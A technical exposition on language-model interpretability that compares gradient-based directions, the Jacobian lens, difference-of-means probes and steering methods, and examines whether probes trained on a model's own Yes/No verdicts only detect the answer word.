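The margin is u · h_final, where h_final is the normalised hidden state after the last layer and u is the difference between the Yes and No rows of the unembedding matrix. Let h be a hidden state at an earlier layer. Adding a small vector δ to h changes h_final by about Jδ. Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which number i of h_final changes with number j of h. The margin therefore changes by

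u · Jδ = (Jᵀu) · δ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Among all changes of the same length, the one that raises the margin most points along

g = Jᵀu

For example, suppose u = (1, 2) and J has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). Then g = Jᵀu = (4, 2). Adding 0.1 to the first number of h raises the margin by 0.4, and adding 0.1 to the second raises it by 0.2. In a real model J has millions of entries, but backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives Jᵀu in one backward pass without writing out J.

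If h is the final normalised state, J is the identity matrix and g equals u, the direction that reproduces every self-label. At earlier layers, g shows which features of the hidden state the rest of the model responds to when it chooses between Yes and No. Adding a constant offset to the margin does not affect g, because the derivative of a constant is zero. Qwen3-0.6B therefore has a gradient on every question, even though its hard labels were all YES.

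The gradient depends on the token as well as the layer. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, used the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" as an example. They took a difference-of-means direction for "green" and calculated how adding it at each token would affect the probability that the next word is "green". Changes at the final token had the most influence on the output in general. But the direction was much better aligned with "green" at the word "green", seven tokens earlier, and adding it there had 3.2 times the effect of adding it at the final token.

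**Probabilities.** It matters whether the experimenter differentiates the margin or the probability of Yes. With p = σ(margin), the gradient of p is

p(1 − p) g

At a margin of 0, p(1 − p) is 0.25. At a margin of 6, p is about 0.9975 and p(1 − p) is about 0.0025, so the gradient is a hundred times shorter. It still points the same way, and the experimenter can rescale it for a single statement. The difference in length becomes a problem when the experimenter averages gradients. In a set of 99 statements with margins of 6 and one with a margin of 0, the uncertain statement has about as much weight in the average as the other 99 together.

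Using log-probabilities fixes this problem only when the model is sure of No. The gradient of log p is (1 − p)g, which has nearly its full length in that case but almost vanishes when the model is sure of Yes. Differentiating the margin avoids the problem in both cases.

Shafran and Geva describe the same effect for any set of words that express a concept. They show that, to first order, the change in the words' total probability is the product of three factors: how much the intervention changes the logits in general, how much room the current probabilities leave for the concept, and how well the intervention is aligned with the concept. In 16,000 passages of web text, interventions had 84% less effect when the first factor was low and 95% less when the second was. When alignment was low, the intervention could make the concept's words less likely. With only two answer tokens, the product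 reduces to p(1 − p) times the change in the margin.

### One gradient or an average of many

The gradient for one statement describes only the effect of small changes to the hidden state in that text. To get a single direction for many statements, the experimenter can average their gradients. Because u is the same for every statement, this gives the same result as averaging the Jacobians and applying u once.

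Averaging gradients can discard information the model uses. Suppose the first number in h is 1 if the city in a sentence is in the country named, and −1 if not. The second number is 1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for sentences with "not". A later layer multiplies the two to get the margin.

| Statement | h | Margin | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Paris is not in France | (1, −1) | −1 | (−1, 1) |
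| Paris is in Spain | (−1, 1) | −1 | (1, −1) |
| Paris is not in Spain | (−1, −1) | 1 | (−1, −1) |

The model answers all four correctly, and each gradient gives a direction that raises that statement's margin, but their average is (0, 0). Averaging over the affirmative statements alone would give (1, 0), which has the wrong effect on negated ones.

Local directions vary a great deal in real models. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would best promote a concept's words at a given point in a text, for 50 concepts and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. This direction is similar to the gradient but adjusted for how sensitive the output is to each change. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different texts were nearly at right angles. In later layers they were more alike, but their cosine stayed below 0.2 for most of the models. When a direction from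 one text was used in another, its alignment was less than 10% of that of the second text's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later layers.

Their texts were varied and open-ended. Forced-answer prompts all end with the same question, so their gradients may well point in more similar directions. An experimenter can check this by computing the cosines between the gradients of individual statements before averaging them.

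### Reading a signal and describing it

A gradient direction and a difference-of-means direction can differ even when the model is always right and every gradient is the same. Suppose the two numbers in a hidden state always agree, so that h is (1, 1) for every true statement and (−1, −1) for every false one. Later layers read only the first number, and the margin is four times its value. Then

difference of means: (1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2), which points along (1, 1)

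gradient: (4, 0), which points along (1, 0)

The model answers every statement correctly here, so self-labels give the same difference of means as external labels. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights also gives (1, 1), because both numbers predict the labels equally well. Only an intervention, or a statement on which the two numbers differ, can show that the model's answer does not depend on the second.

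Adding (0, 1) to the hidden state of a false statement raises its score on the difference-of-means probe from −4 to −2 but leaves the margin at −4. Adding a vector of length 1 along (1, 1), the difference-of-means direction, raises the margin by about 2.8, compared with 4 along (1, 0). Ablation, which removes a hidden state's component along a direction, is less informative because ablating either direction reduces the margin to 0. Ablating (1, 1) turns both hidden states into (0, 0), so the margin becomes 0 even though the second component of (1, 1) has no effect on the answer.

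*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same point as Marks and Tegmark. The difference of means follows the way hidden states change with a concept, if other factors are controlled, while a probe may learn a different direction that detects the concept more accurately. Suppose the first number in h is a truth signal plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. Truth changes only the first number, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). The best probe is (1, −1), which subtracts the noise, even though the second number alone contains no information about truth.

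The gradient gives a third direction, determined by how the later layers use the hidden state. If those layers also subtracted the noise, the gradient would match the probe in this example. If they used only part of the available signal, it could match neither of the other two directions. Fel and colleagues show that the output of a linear readout with weights w is independent of a direction v exactly when w · v = 0, however well a probe along v detects the concept.

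### SelfControl

*Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents SelfControl, an early method for controlling text with these gradients.

1. Give the model a prompt and sample a response.
2. Append a question about the response, called a suffix, such as "Your response was happy. Yes or No?"
3. Compute the score σ(log P(Yes) − log P(No)), which is σ(margin).
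4. Holding the response fixed, differentiate the score with respect to the keys and values of the prompt's tokens at every layer. These are vectors computed from the hidden states, and later tokens use them to take in information from earlier ones.
5. Add the gradient to the keys and values, searching for a step size that raises the score.
6. Sample several new responses, keep the one with the highest score, and repeat from step 4.

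The score is the model's judgment of its own response, but the experimenter chooses the question and which answer to push towards. The method therefore maximises the score and never uses the model's answer as a label. Because the score is a probability, its gradient shrinks as it approaches 0 or 1. The search over step sizes compensates for this by scaling up small gradients when needed.

The gradient shows how to make the model judge an existing response more favourably. Step 4 leaves open whether the same change also makes the next response better, so this has to be tested.

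Repeating these steps for every prompt is slow, so Cai and colleagues also trained a small module to reproduce the result. They ran SelfControl on 100 prompts, collected up to 800 pairs of inputs and altered internal vectors, and kept the pairs with high scores. They then trained the module, a prefix of artificial tokens placed before the prompt at each layer, to bring the model's internal vectors as close as possible to the altered ones. The prefix works on new prompts and needs no gradients when the model runs.

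| Test | No control | SelfControl | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7b | 0.440 | 0.285 | 0.314 |
| Toxicity, Mistral-7B | 0.427 | 0.282 | 0.259 |
| Toxicity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 0.312 | 0.259 |
| Correct email addresses revealed | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| School mathematics problems solved, Mistral-7B | 26.6% | 37.3% | 27.1% |
| Running time in seconds | 5.8 | 54.6 | 5.8 |

A separate service, Perspective API, scored the toxicity, so the improvement does not depend on the model's own rating of its text. On mathematics, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning scored 35.0%, close to SelfControl's score, and another decoding method scored 42.0%. Results on emotions were mixed. SelfControl reduced the anger score from 1.56 to 1.35, while a plain instruction reduced it to 1.14. SelfControl also slightly increased disgust.

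Cai and colleagues also tested true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets on a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, using only the first gradient. Accuracy rose from 91.7% to 97.7% on affirmative sentences about cities but barely changed on negated ones (55.8% to 55.9%).

As a control, Cai and colleagues replaced the gradient with a random vector but still searched for the step size that gave the best score. Toxicity fell to 0.264 in Llama-2-7b, lower than with the gradient, and was 0.296 in Mistral-7B, slightly higher than with the gradient. Much of the reduction in toxicity therefore seems to come from trying several changes and keeping the ones the model rates best, rather than from the gradient. They ran this control only for toxicity, and the gradient may matter more for the other tasks.

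### Prescribed answers

The gradient can come from a model other than the one under study. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a second model, the decoder, to answer questions about the hidden states of the target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The decoder starts as a copy of the target. In place of ordinary input, it receives the target's hidden states from layer 15, followed by a question such as "What is the assistant's persona?" They trained it on 16,732 examples in which the target had been given a goal, a persona or some information, and OpenAI's o1-preview had written questions and answers about what the target had been given.

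To steer the target, the experimenter writes a question and the desired answer, for example "Is [the hidden state] biased? No". The gradient of the decoder's log-probability for that answer shows how to change the hidden state. The decoder learned to judge such answers from external labels. Pan and colleagues use the gradient to update the target's weights, which produces a changed model rather than a direction to add to the hidden state.

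When the target had secret instructions to play a famous person, the decoder identified the person from the hidden states of the user's messages more often than GPT-4 did from the whole conversation. The margin was 18.7 percentage points on a hard set of 25 scientists and 2.7 on an easier set. On questions about people and places mentioned in a text, the decoder beat linear probes by an average of 32.2 points. Of the methods Pan and colleagues tested, only the decoder significantly reduced the effect of stereotypes on the target's probabilities.

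A separate decoder makes the steering less circular. In the example with two numbers that always agree, a decoder could learn to read only the second. Steering along its gradient, (0, 1), would then raise the decoder's score but leave the target's answer unchanged. So if steering with the decoder's gradient changes the target's behaviour, that is evidence that both models use something in common.

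**Truth cones.** *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) used gradients to search for several truth directions at once. These directions form a cone, which is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular vectors with weights of zero or more. Every direction in the cone should affect the model's answers to statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" when its output is limited to Yes and No.

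Yu and colleagues write that they replace external labels with the model's forced choice, but the loss they minimise prescribes the answers. For a candidate vector v, it has three terms:

- For statements that the dataset marks as false, adding v should make the model answer Yes. The penalty is −log P(Yes).
- For statements marked as true, ablating v should make the model answer No. The penalty is −log P(No).
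- On ordinary instructions, ablating v should leave the model's next 30 tokens as they were. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ.

The dataset's labels determine which statements go into which term, and the desired answer is always the opposite of the correct one. The model's original output is a target only in the third term. Using the labels instead of the model's own answers has little effect on the data in these experiments, because the models answered nearly all the statements correctly. With a less accurate model, the first term would include false statements that the model already accepted, so the desired answer would be the Yes it was already giving.

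Each training step follows the local gradient averaged over a batch of statements, which is recalculated as v changes. Log-probabilities work well here because the gradient of −log P(Yes) has nearly its full length when the model is sure of No.

The searches worked best at 60% to 75% of the model's depth. Ablating a single direction, listed in the results as difference of means, made 98.6% to 100% of correct answers wrong. Yu and colleagues then tested 64 random directions from each cone. In five-dimensional cones, these changed 97.3% to 100% of the answers in the three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, but only 65.3% in Qwen2.5-3B and 27.1% in Gemma-2-2B. The effect on unrelated instructions was small, with an average KL divergence of at most 0.045.

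In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each cone had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of means, and the others had cosines of around 10⁻⁹. Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference of means captures only one part of how the model represents truth. The near-zero cosines are weak evidence for this because they probably come from how the search constructed the vectors. Unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions typically have larger cosines, around 0.01 or 0.02. The switching rates are better evidence that more than one direction can change the answers.

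These directions may not represent truth. Yes was always the correct answer for true statements, so a direction for agreeing in general would satisfy the first two terms equally well. When Yu and colleagues removed the limit on the output, the models sometimes answered "Sí" or "Nein" after the intervention. This suggests that the directions affect more than one English word, but a general tendency to agree or disagree would do the same.

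### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens averages gradients over ordinary text and uses no statements or questions about truth. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer, they computed Jacobians, which measure how a small change in the hidden state at one token affects the final hidden state at that token and every later one. They then averaged the Jacobians over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 passages. The lens multiplies a hidden state by its layer's average Jacobian, then applies the model's usual normalisation and unembedding matrix to give a score for every token in the vocabulary.

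A Jacobian from a single text reflects both the model's general tendency to say a word when the hidden state has some feature and how the feature is used in that particular text. Averaging over texts is meant to keep only the general tendency. The logit lens, an older method, applies the unembedding matrix directly to earlier hidden states, as if the Jacobian were the identity. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens gives readable results in earlier layers.

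The lens also gives one direction for each token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) writes this direction as Jᵀ times the token's row of the unembedding matrix, after multiplying the row by the fixed factors in the final normalisation. Subtracting the No direction from the Yes direction therefore gives an averaged form of the margin's gradient. Unlike an average over forced-answer prompts, it uses texts unrelated to the question and also counts later tokens. Its target is whatever the model might say, so it uses no prescribed answers, forced answers or external labels.

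Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment that closely matches the contrast between (1, 1) and (1, 0). They computed a difference of means for each concept by recording the model's hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, then subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each resulting vector into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

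In the test, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the concept it had chosen with another, for example soccer with rugby, using either the lens part of the vectors or the remainder at equal strength. The new concept was among the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials with the lens part and in 5% with the remainder, which made up over nine-tenths of the variance. With the pure lens directions, the figure was 88%.

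Some of this is true by construction, because the lens selects directions for their effect on output words. The low figure for the remainder is more surprising. It means most of a difference-of-means vector can describe how a concept appears in the hidden states without doing much to make the model name it. The result is about naming concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues did not split a truth direction this way.

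The Jacobian lens is approximate and has directions only for single-token concepts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, accepts the main claims and expects the lens to have some practical uses, such as suggesting explanations for a model's unusual behaviour, but to be limited. A variant called the R-lens uses a modified backward pass. Gong and colleagues built a method on top of each lens for finding phrases such as "black hole". Across 2,400 prompts and five models, the method ranked the right phrase among the top ten 54.5% of the time with the R-lens and 36.6% with the Jacobian lens, so how the gradient is computed matters a good deal.

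### Gradient directions and probes compared

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, compared the Jacobian lens with a linear probe in Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English text. They put false claims about 25 facts into prompts in five ways, for a total of 125 prompts. One way was to take the claim for granted, as in asking how many inhabitants London, the capital of France, has. The model accepted the false claim in 29 prompts, 18 of which took it for granted.

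Davide and Collovà then used a lens and a probe to look for signs of the truth in the model's hidden states for those 29 cases. The lens succeeded if the correct word, such as "Paris", was among its ten highest-scoring tokens in layers 19 to 29. The probe, a logistic regression trained with external labels on 640 prompts about 64 other facts, succeeded if it classified the premise as false.

| Method | Errors detected, of 29 | False alarms, of 20 true premises |
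|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 25 | – |
| Logit lens | 21 | – |
| Probe within layers 19–29 | 14 | 5 |
| Probe at its best layer, 10 | 18 | 4 |

The difference between 25 and 14 is statistically significant (p = 0.013), but the difference between 25 and 18 is not (p = 0.12). The tasks also differed, since the experimenter specified which word to look for with the lens, while the probe had to recognise false premises in general. The lens's 25 detections are hard to compare with the probe's because the lens produces a ranking rather than a yes-or-no classification, and so has no false-alarm rate.

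The interventions gave a clearer contrast. In the 25 cases where the lens had found the correct word, Davide and Collovà ablated the lens direction of the false word ("London") at every token in layers 19 to 29 and had the model answer again. Two people judged the answers without knowing which intervention had produced them. The answer became correct in 11 cases and got worse in three. Ablating a random direction, the direction of an unrelated word, that of the correct word or the probe's direction corrected no answers. Ablating the probe's direction changed only three answers.

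Davide and Collovà conclude from this that being able to read a concept from hidden states does not imply control over what the model says. The experiment supports that conclusion for this probe, but it doesn't show that gradients made the difference. Ablating the false word's unembedding row, with no Jacobian, worked about equally well. By an automatic check, it brought back the correct word in 12 cases, compared with 13 for the lens. Both successful directions were specific to the false word the model was about to use, while the probe had one direction for all facts.

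Ablating a word's direction also makes it hard for the model to produce that word. When Davide and Collovà ablated the correct word's direction on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly, the word disappeared from 99 answers. The model still wrote fluent sentences, such as one in which an "Italian painter" painted the Mona Lisa. So some of the 11 corrections may have happened because the ablation blocked the wrong name and left the right one as the next best choice. A fairer test of probes would use a difference-of-means direction from the same 640 prompts, since logistic regression weights can be a poor description of how a concept appears in the hidden states.

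**Tracing both targets.** Another way to compare a probe's score with a model's output is to trace which parts of the model contribute to each. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They replaced some of each model's components with an approximation made up of many simple features, few of which are active at once. They then traced which features contributed to the score of a linear probe, trained on a dataset's labels, and which contributed to the logit of the next token. Finally, they ablated the features found by only the first trace, only the second, or both.

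| Gemma-2-2B: features ablated | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truth score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Found only from the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Found only from the logit | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Found from both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The two sets of features have largely separate effects for toxicity, but much less so for truth. Features that contribute to both the probe and the output account for most of the truth score, and ablating the features found only from the probe changes a quarter of the next tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, ablating the probe-only features left the truth score almost unchanged, so there is no evidence of a separate truth mechanism in that model.

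The next token in this experiment was whatever followed the text, which often has little to do with whether a statement is true, so we should expect some separation. For self-labels, the relevant comparison would trace the probe's score and the margin on the same forced-answer prompts. I would expect more overlap there.

Shafran and Geva tried to combine the advantages of both approaches. They trained linear probes on generated texts that did or did not express a concept, and restricted the probes' weights to the 128 directions in which small changes had the most effect on the output. These "causal probes" steered better than ordinary ones, with median improvements ranging from 17% in Llama-3.1-8B to 118% in Gemma-2-9B, and were only slightly less accurate at detecting concepts (90.4% versus 93.8%). But the difference of means, which needs no gradients, often steered about as well as the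 causal probes. It is therefore a strong baseline for steering, even though much of it may have no effect on the output.

### Raising Yes by construction

A gradient direction avoids one kind of circularity, because nobody trains it to predict the answers, but it has another. Adding εg to a hidden state, for a small positive ε, changes the margin by about

g · εg = ε‖g‖²

which is positive whenever g is not zero. With g = (4, 2) and ε = 0.1, the margin rises by 2. This holds for true statements, false ones and statements about invented cities. A direction built to raise Yes will raise Yes, and an experiment that reports only more Yes answers has confirmed the calculus.

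If g is similar for all statements, adding it raises all their margins by similar amounts. This is the same as increasing the offset, so more answers change to Yes but the margin's AUROC does not improve. A direction that encoded only a preference for the word "Yes" would behave the same way.

Experimenters should therefore judge steering on behaviour that wasn't used to find the direction. For example, given the false statement that Tiztoutine is in Niger, an experimenter could compute the gradient from the question "Is this statement true?", add it to the hidden state at the end of the statement, and then ask which currency a visitor to the town would need. If the model now recommends Niger's currency instead of Morocco's, the intervention has changed something the model uses for more than the Yes-or-No answer. If only the Yes-or-No answer changes, the direction may affect nothing else.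 The experimenter should also test random directions of the same length, with the same search over strengths, because a random vector did so well in SelfControl.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a test of this kind with the lens direction for "lightning". They wrote a user message saying that a thought might have been implanted in the model and asking what it was, then added the direction to the hidden states of that message. The model reported lightning when it answered the question but did not output the word earlier in its response, so the direction did more than make the word more likely everywhere.

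Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, trains with gradients on one task and tests on another. His method uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the word "honest" or "dishonest", and learns an adjustment to the model's layers. At a setting of +1, the adjustment moves the hidden states one way along the difference between the pair's hidden states, and at −1 it moves them the opposite way. Other loss terms keep the output coherent and make the model's preferences change in a consistent order. The experimenter chooses the two words but labels no answers, and afterwards uses a small validation set to identify which setting corresponds to "honest".

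Clark trained on 800 such pairs and tested on 1,360 moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with other values. In Gemma-3-1B, the method scored 6.9 times as high as simple instructions to be honest or dishonest, on a measure of how reliably the two settings push answers in opposite directions. Steering with a plain difference between hidden states failed. According to Clark, such a difference captures directions that separate the two kinds of prompt but do not necessarily control behaviour. The method adjusts whole layers rather than adding one vector, and its results varied considerably between training runs, especially in larger models. Success on the dilemmas is still better evidence than a higher score on the training prompts would be, because Clark did not optimise the adjustment for the dilemma answers.

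## Tests that change the question but not the statement

If a model assesses a proposed answer as correct, it should output Yes to "Is the proposed answer correct?" and No to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" Experimenters can use this pair of questions to test a self-labelled probe for circularity. A probe that has learned to detect an upcoming Yes should rank answers backwards under the second question, while one that has learned to detect the model's assessment should work under both.

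Jang and colleagues call the model's assessment of an answer the judgment and its yes-or-no response the verdict. A probe may pick up both, because the two match while the question stays the same. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 if the model judges the answer correct and −1 if not, and the second is 3 before a Yes and −3 before a No.

| | "Is it correct?" | "Is it incorrect?" |
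|---|---|---|
| Judged correct | (1, 3) | (1, −3) |
| Judged incorrect | (−1, −3) | (−1, 3) |

The difference of means under the ordinary question is (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6). Along this direction, the two kinds of answer score 20 and −20 under the ordinary question but −16 and 16 under the negated question, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. If the second number were always 1 or −1, the direction would be (2, 2), every score under the negated question would be 0, and the AUROC would be 0.5.

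The test works only if the model follows the negation. When Villuri and colleagues negated the question for Qwen3-0.6B, its accuracy fell from 50% to 38%, because its large offset toward YES kept it answering YES to most questions. A probe that detects the word YES would have passed on those questions, because the model's answer had not changed.

### Removing what changes with the instruction

Jang and colleagues mainly used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Each model answered about 800 questions from each of four datasets, which cover school mathematics (GSM8K), exam subjects (MMLU), school science (ARC-Challenge) and general knowledge (TriviaQA). It then judged whether each of its answers was correct. Two combinations of model and dataset had fewer than 100 wrong answers, so the main results cover the other 14.

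The models gave their verdicts in seven ordinary formats: Yes/No, True/False, A/B, B/A, 1/0, Correct/Incorrect and a short sentence. The first option in each pair meant that the answer was correct. Four other conditions were harder: one negated the question, and three used formats in which No, False or 0 meant correct.

The main probe uses external labels from the benchmarks. Jang and colleagues computed it as a difference of means, using the final-layer hidden state just before the verdict under the ordinary Yes/No question. They then applied the same direction and scaling to the other conditions.

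To separate judgment from verdict, the researchers compared hidden states for the same input under two instructions. In the two-number example, subtracting one state from the other gives (0, 6) for an answer judged correct and (0, −6) for one judged incorrect. The judgment cancels, leaving only the verdict, which lies along (0, 1). Removing that component from the probe's direction (2, 6) leaves (2, 0), which works under both questions.

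With real hidden states, the procedure has three steps.

1. Compute the paired differences for many inputs, and subtract their average. This takes out any shift that the new instruction causes for every input alike.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the few directions along which the remaining differences vary most. These directions span what Jang and colleagues call the expression subspace.
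3. Remove the probe's component within that subspace. If the columns of E are the directions and w is the probe, the new probe is (I − EEᵀ)w.

The subspace typically had eight dimensions, out of several thousand, but it contained about half of the squared length of the probe's direction. Estimating it requires no benchmark labels. The pairs came from five of the ordinary formats, and from ordinary and negated questions in two other tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another (ANLI) and whether a response is safe (BeaverTails). None of the pairs came from the four harder conditions.

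### Results with benchmark labels

The table gives AUROCs against the benchmark labels, averaged over the 14 combinations.

| Condition | Original probe | Probe after removal | Probe trained on this condition | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Yes/No question | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 | 0.788 |
| Negated question | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| No means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |
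| False means correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |
| 0 means correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.769 |

Changing only the answer symbols did little harm. The original probe scored 0.798 on the A/B format, for example. It failed when an affirmative answer meant "incorrect", but removing the subspace restored nearly all of the lost performance. The difference was even larger on the other two tasks, where removal raised the score from 0.504 to 0.827 on negated entailment questions and from 0.480 to 0.891 on negated safety questions. Jang and colleagues also recorded predictions for Gemma-2-9B before running it. On that model, removal raised the score on the negated question from 0.545 to 0.798.

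The averages combine very different results. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B followed the negation well. Its verdicts kept an AUROC of 0.853, while the original probe ranked the answers mostly backwards, at 0.174. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B mostly failed to follow the negation. Its verdicts fell to 0.351, but the probe still scored 0.733. Across the combinations of model and dataset, the probe's score tended to fall further where the model more often produced the right word for the negated question (a rank correlation of 0.62). A probe that partly reads the answer word should behave this way. This probe was trained on external labels, but they don't prevent a probe from learning the answer word when the model is usually right, because the word and the label then mostly coincide.

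The repair used negated questions from the other two tasks, though none from the correctness task. A subspace estimated from the five formats alone raised the AUROC under negation to 0.733, only about half of the recovery, while three directions from the negation pairs were enough for almost all of it. The size of the original failure also depends on the kind of probe, since a logistic regression with a tuned penalty scored 0.732 under negation without any removal. An experimenter who has labelled examples in both the A/B and B/A formats can do without the subspace, since a difference of means computed from them reached 0.794.

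The repair seems specific to the subspace. Removing the directions that best identify which instruction the model received made almost no difference, and neither did removing random directions.

### A probe fitted to the model's own verdicts

Jang and colleagues repeated the test with self-labels. They split the training examples by the sign of the model's Yes/No margin, computed the difference of means, and removed the same subspace, using no benchmark labels at any stage. The target was the model's verdict on the ordinary question, even when the hidden state came from a different prompt. One combination had no usable verdicts, which left 13. The figures are median AUROCs.

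| Hidden states from | Self-labelled probe | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Yes/No question | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| A/B format | 0.977 | 0.969 |
| 0 means correct | 0.917 | 0.963 |
| False means correct | 0.727 | 0.910 |
| No means correct | 0.628 | 0.913 |
| Negated question | 0.354 | 0.924 |

The first column is the clearest demonstration of circularity in this literature. A probe that predicted the model's verdicts almost perfectly did worse than guessing when the question changed, although the model was assessing the same answers. The probe worked nearly as well when the model replied with letters, so it had learned something closer to affirmation in general, not just the token Yes. Affirmation no longer matches the model's judgment in the same way when affirming means "incorrect".

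After the removal, the probe predicted the ordinary verdict from the negated prompt at a median of 0.924. It predicted the model's verdict on the negated question at a median of only 0.675, and it was worse at this in every combination. When Jang and colleagues looked only at cases where the two verdicts expressed opposite judgments, the probe predicted the ordinary verdict at 0.953. They conclude that the judgment stayed the same and only its expression changed.

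The figure of 0.953 is weaker evidence than it looks. If the two verdicts express opposite judgments, the model must have output the same word both times.

| Ordinary question | Negated question | Judgments expressed | What a probe for the word Yes predicts from the negated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Same | The opposite of the ordinary verdict |
| No | Yes | Same | The opposite of the ordinary verdict |
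| Yes | Yes | Opposite | The ordinary verdict |
| No | No | Opposite | The ordinary verdict |

A probe that read only the word would therefore score 1 on the cases where the verdicts disagree. We need the cases where the verdicts agree and the word changes to tell whether a probe reads the word or the judgment. Jang and colleagues don't score those cases separately, but some combinations consist mostly of them. In the four combinations with the most agreement (79% to 90% of cases), the self-labelled probe scored between 0.085 and 0.686 before the removal and between 0.857 and 0.973 after it. A probe that still depended on the word could not have scored so high on these combinations.

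The results are less impressive for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, where the verdicts agreed in only about a quarter of cases. After the removal, the probe scored 0.708 on MMLU and 0.762 on ARC-Challenge, two of the three lowest scores.

The own-verdict test answers one form of the circularity objection. Self-labels can yield a direction that captures more than the word the labels came from, if the experimenter identifies and removes that word's contribution. The objection was largely right when that contribution was not removed.

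This test does not rule out other forms of the objection. A classifier that used only the text of the question and the proposed answer would pass automatically, because it would give the same scores whichever instruction followed. So would a probe on the hidden state at the end of the proposed answer, which the model computes before it reads the instruction. Stability under negation therefore cannot distinguish a judgment from familiarity, length or any other fixed feature of the input. The externally labelled results are somewhat reassuring, because the AUROC of 0.802 under negation is well above the 0.741 that Jang and colleagues found before the question. Part of what survived negation therefore became readable only once the model was asked. It would still be worth training a text classifier, and a probe on another model's hidden states, on the same verdicts.

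Training the probe to predict the ordinary verdict also gives that verdict an advantage. One reason to treat the ordinary verdict as the better record of the judgment is that it agrees more closely with the benchmark labels (0.788, against 0.665 for the negated verdict). The converse experiment would train the probe on verdicts to the negated question and test which verdict it tracked after the removal.

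### Where the answer word enters

Jang and colleagues fitted the externally labelled probe at several depths and tested each version on the other conditions at the same depth.

| Depth | Yes/No | No means correct | Negated question | Negated question, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.702 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.781 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| 75% | 0.818 | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.818 |
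| 90% | 0.813 | 0.648 | 0.632 | 0.811 |
| Final layer | 0.815 | 0.640 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

The conditions are almost indistinguishable halfway through the model, begin to diverge by three-quarters of the way through, and are far apart at 90%. The instruction itself can be detected much sooner. When the prompt stated the response format before the question, a linear classifier identified the condition with an AUROC of 0.99 before the model had responded.

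The simplest remedy is therefore to probe halfway through the model's layers. A probe there scored 0.783 under negation without a subspace, only 0.02 below the repaired probe at the final layer. These figures come from external labels, so a probe trained on the model's own answers would need to be tested separately.

**Steering.** Jang and colleagues also added the externally labelled direction to hidden states three-quarters of the way through the model, in units of its standard deviation. They measured the logit of the response that means "correct" minus the logit of the one that means "incorrect". Adding one unit raised this difference by 2.39 in the Yes/No format, 1.30 in A/B and 0.46 in B/A. Random directions, and directions fitted to shuffled labels, changed it by at most 0.005. Verdicts changed modestly. The share of "correct" verdicts rose by 9.3 percentage points in the Yes/No format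 and 2.7 in B/A between subtracting one unit and adding one.

Comparing A/B with B/A helps to separate the judgment from the letter. Suppose the direction adds j to whichever response means "correct" and l to the letter A, and that these effects simply add. Then j + l = 1.30 for A/B and j − l = 0.46 for B/A, so j is about 0.88 and l about 0.42. At half depth the slopes were 0.61 and 0.49, so j is 0.55 and l only 0.06. At 90% depth the B/A slope was −0.16, so pushing towards "correct" slightly favoured the letter that meant "incorrect". This rough calculation suggests that steering in the middle of the model acts on the judgment, while steering near the end acts increasingly on the letter.

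Swapping the meanings of Yes and No would also be a good test of the truth cones of Yu and colleagues, because a direction that represents agreement would push the model towards Yes even when Yes meant "false".

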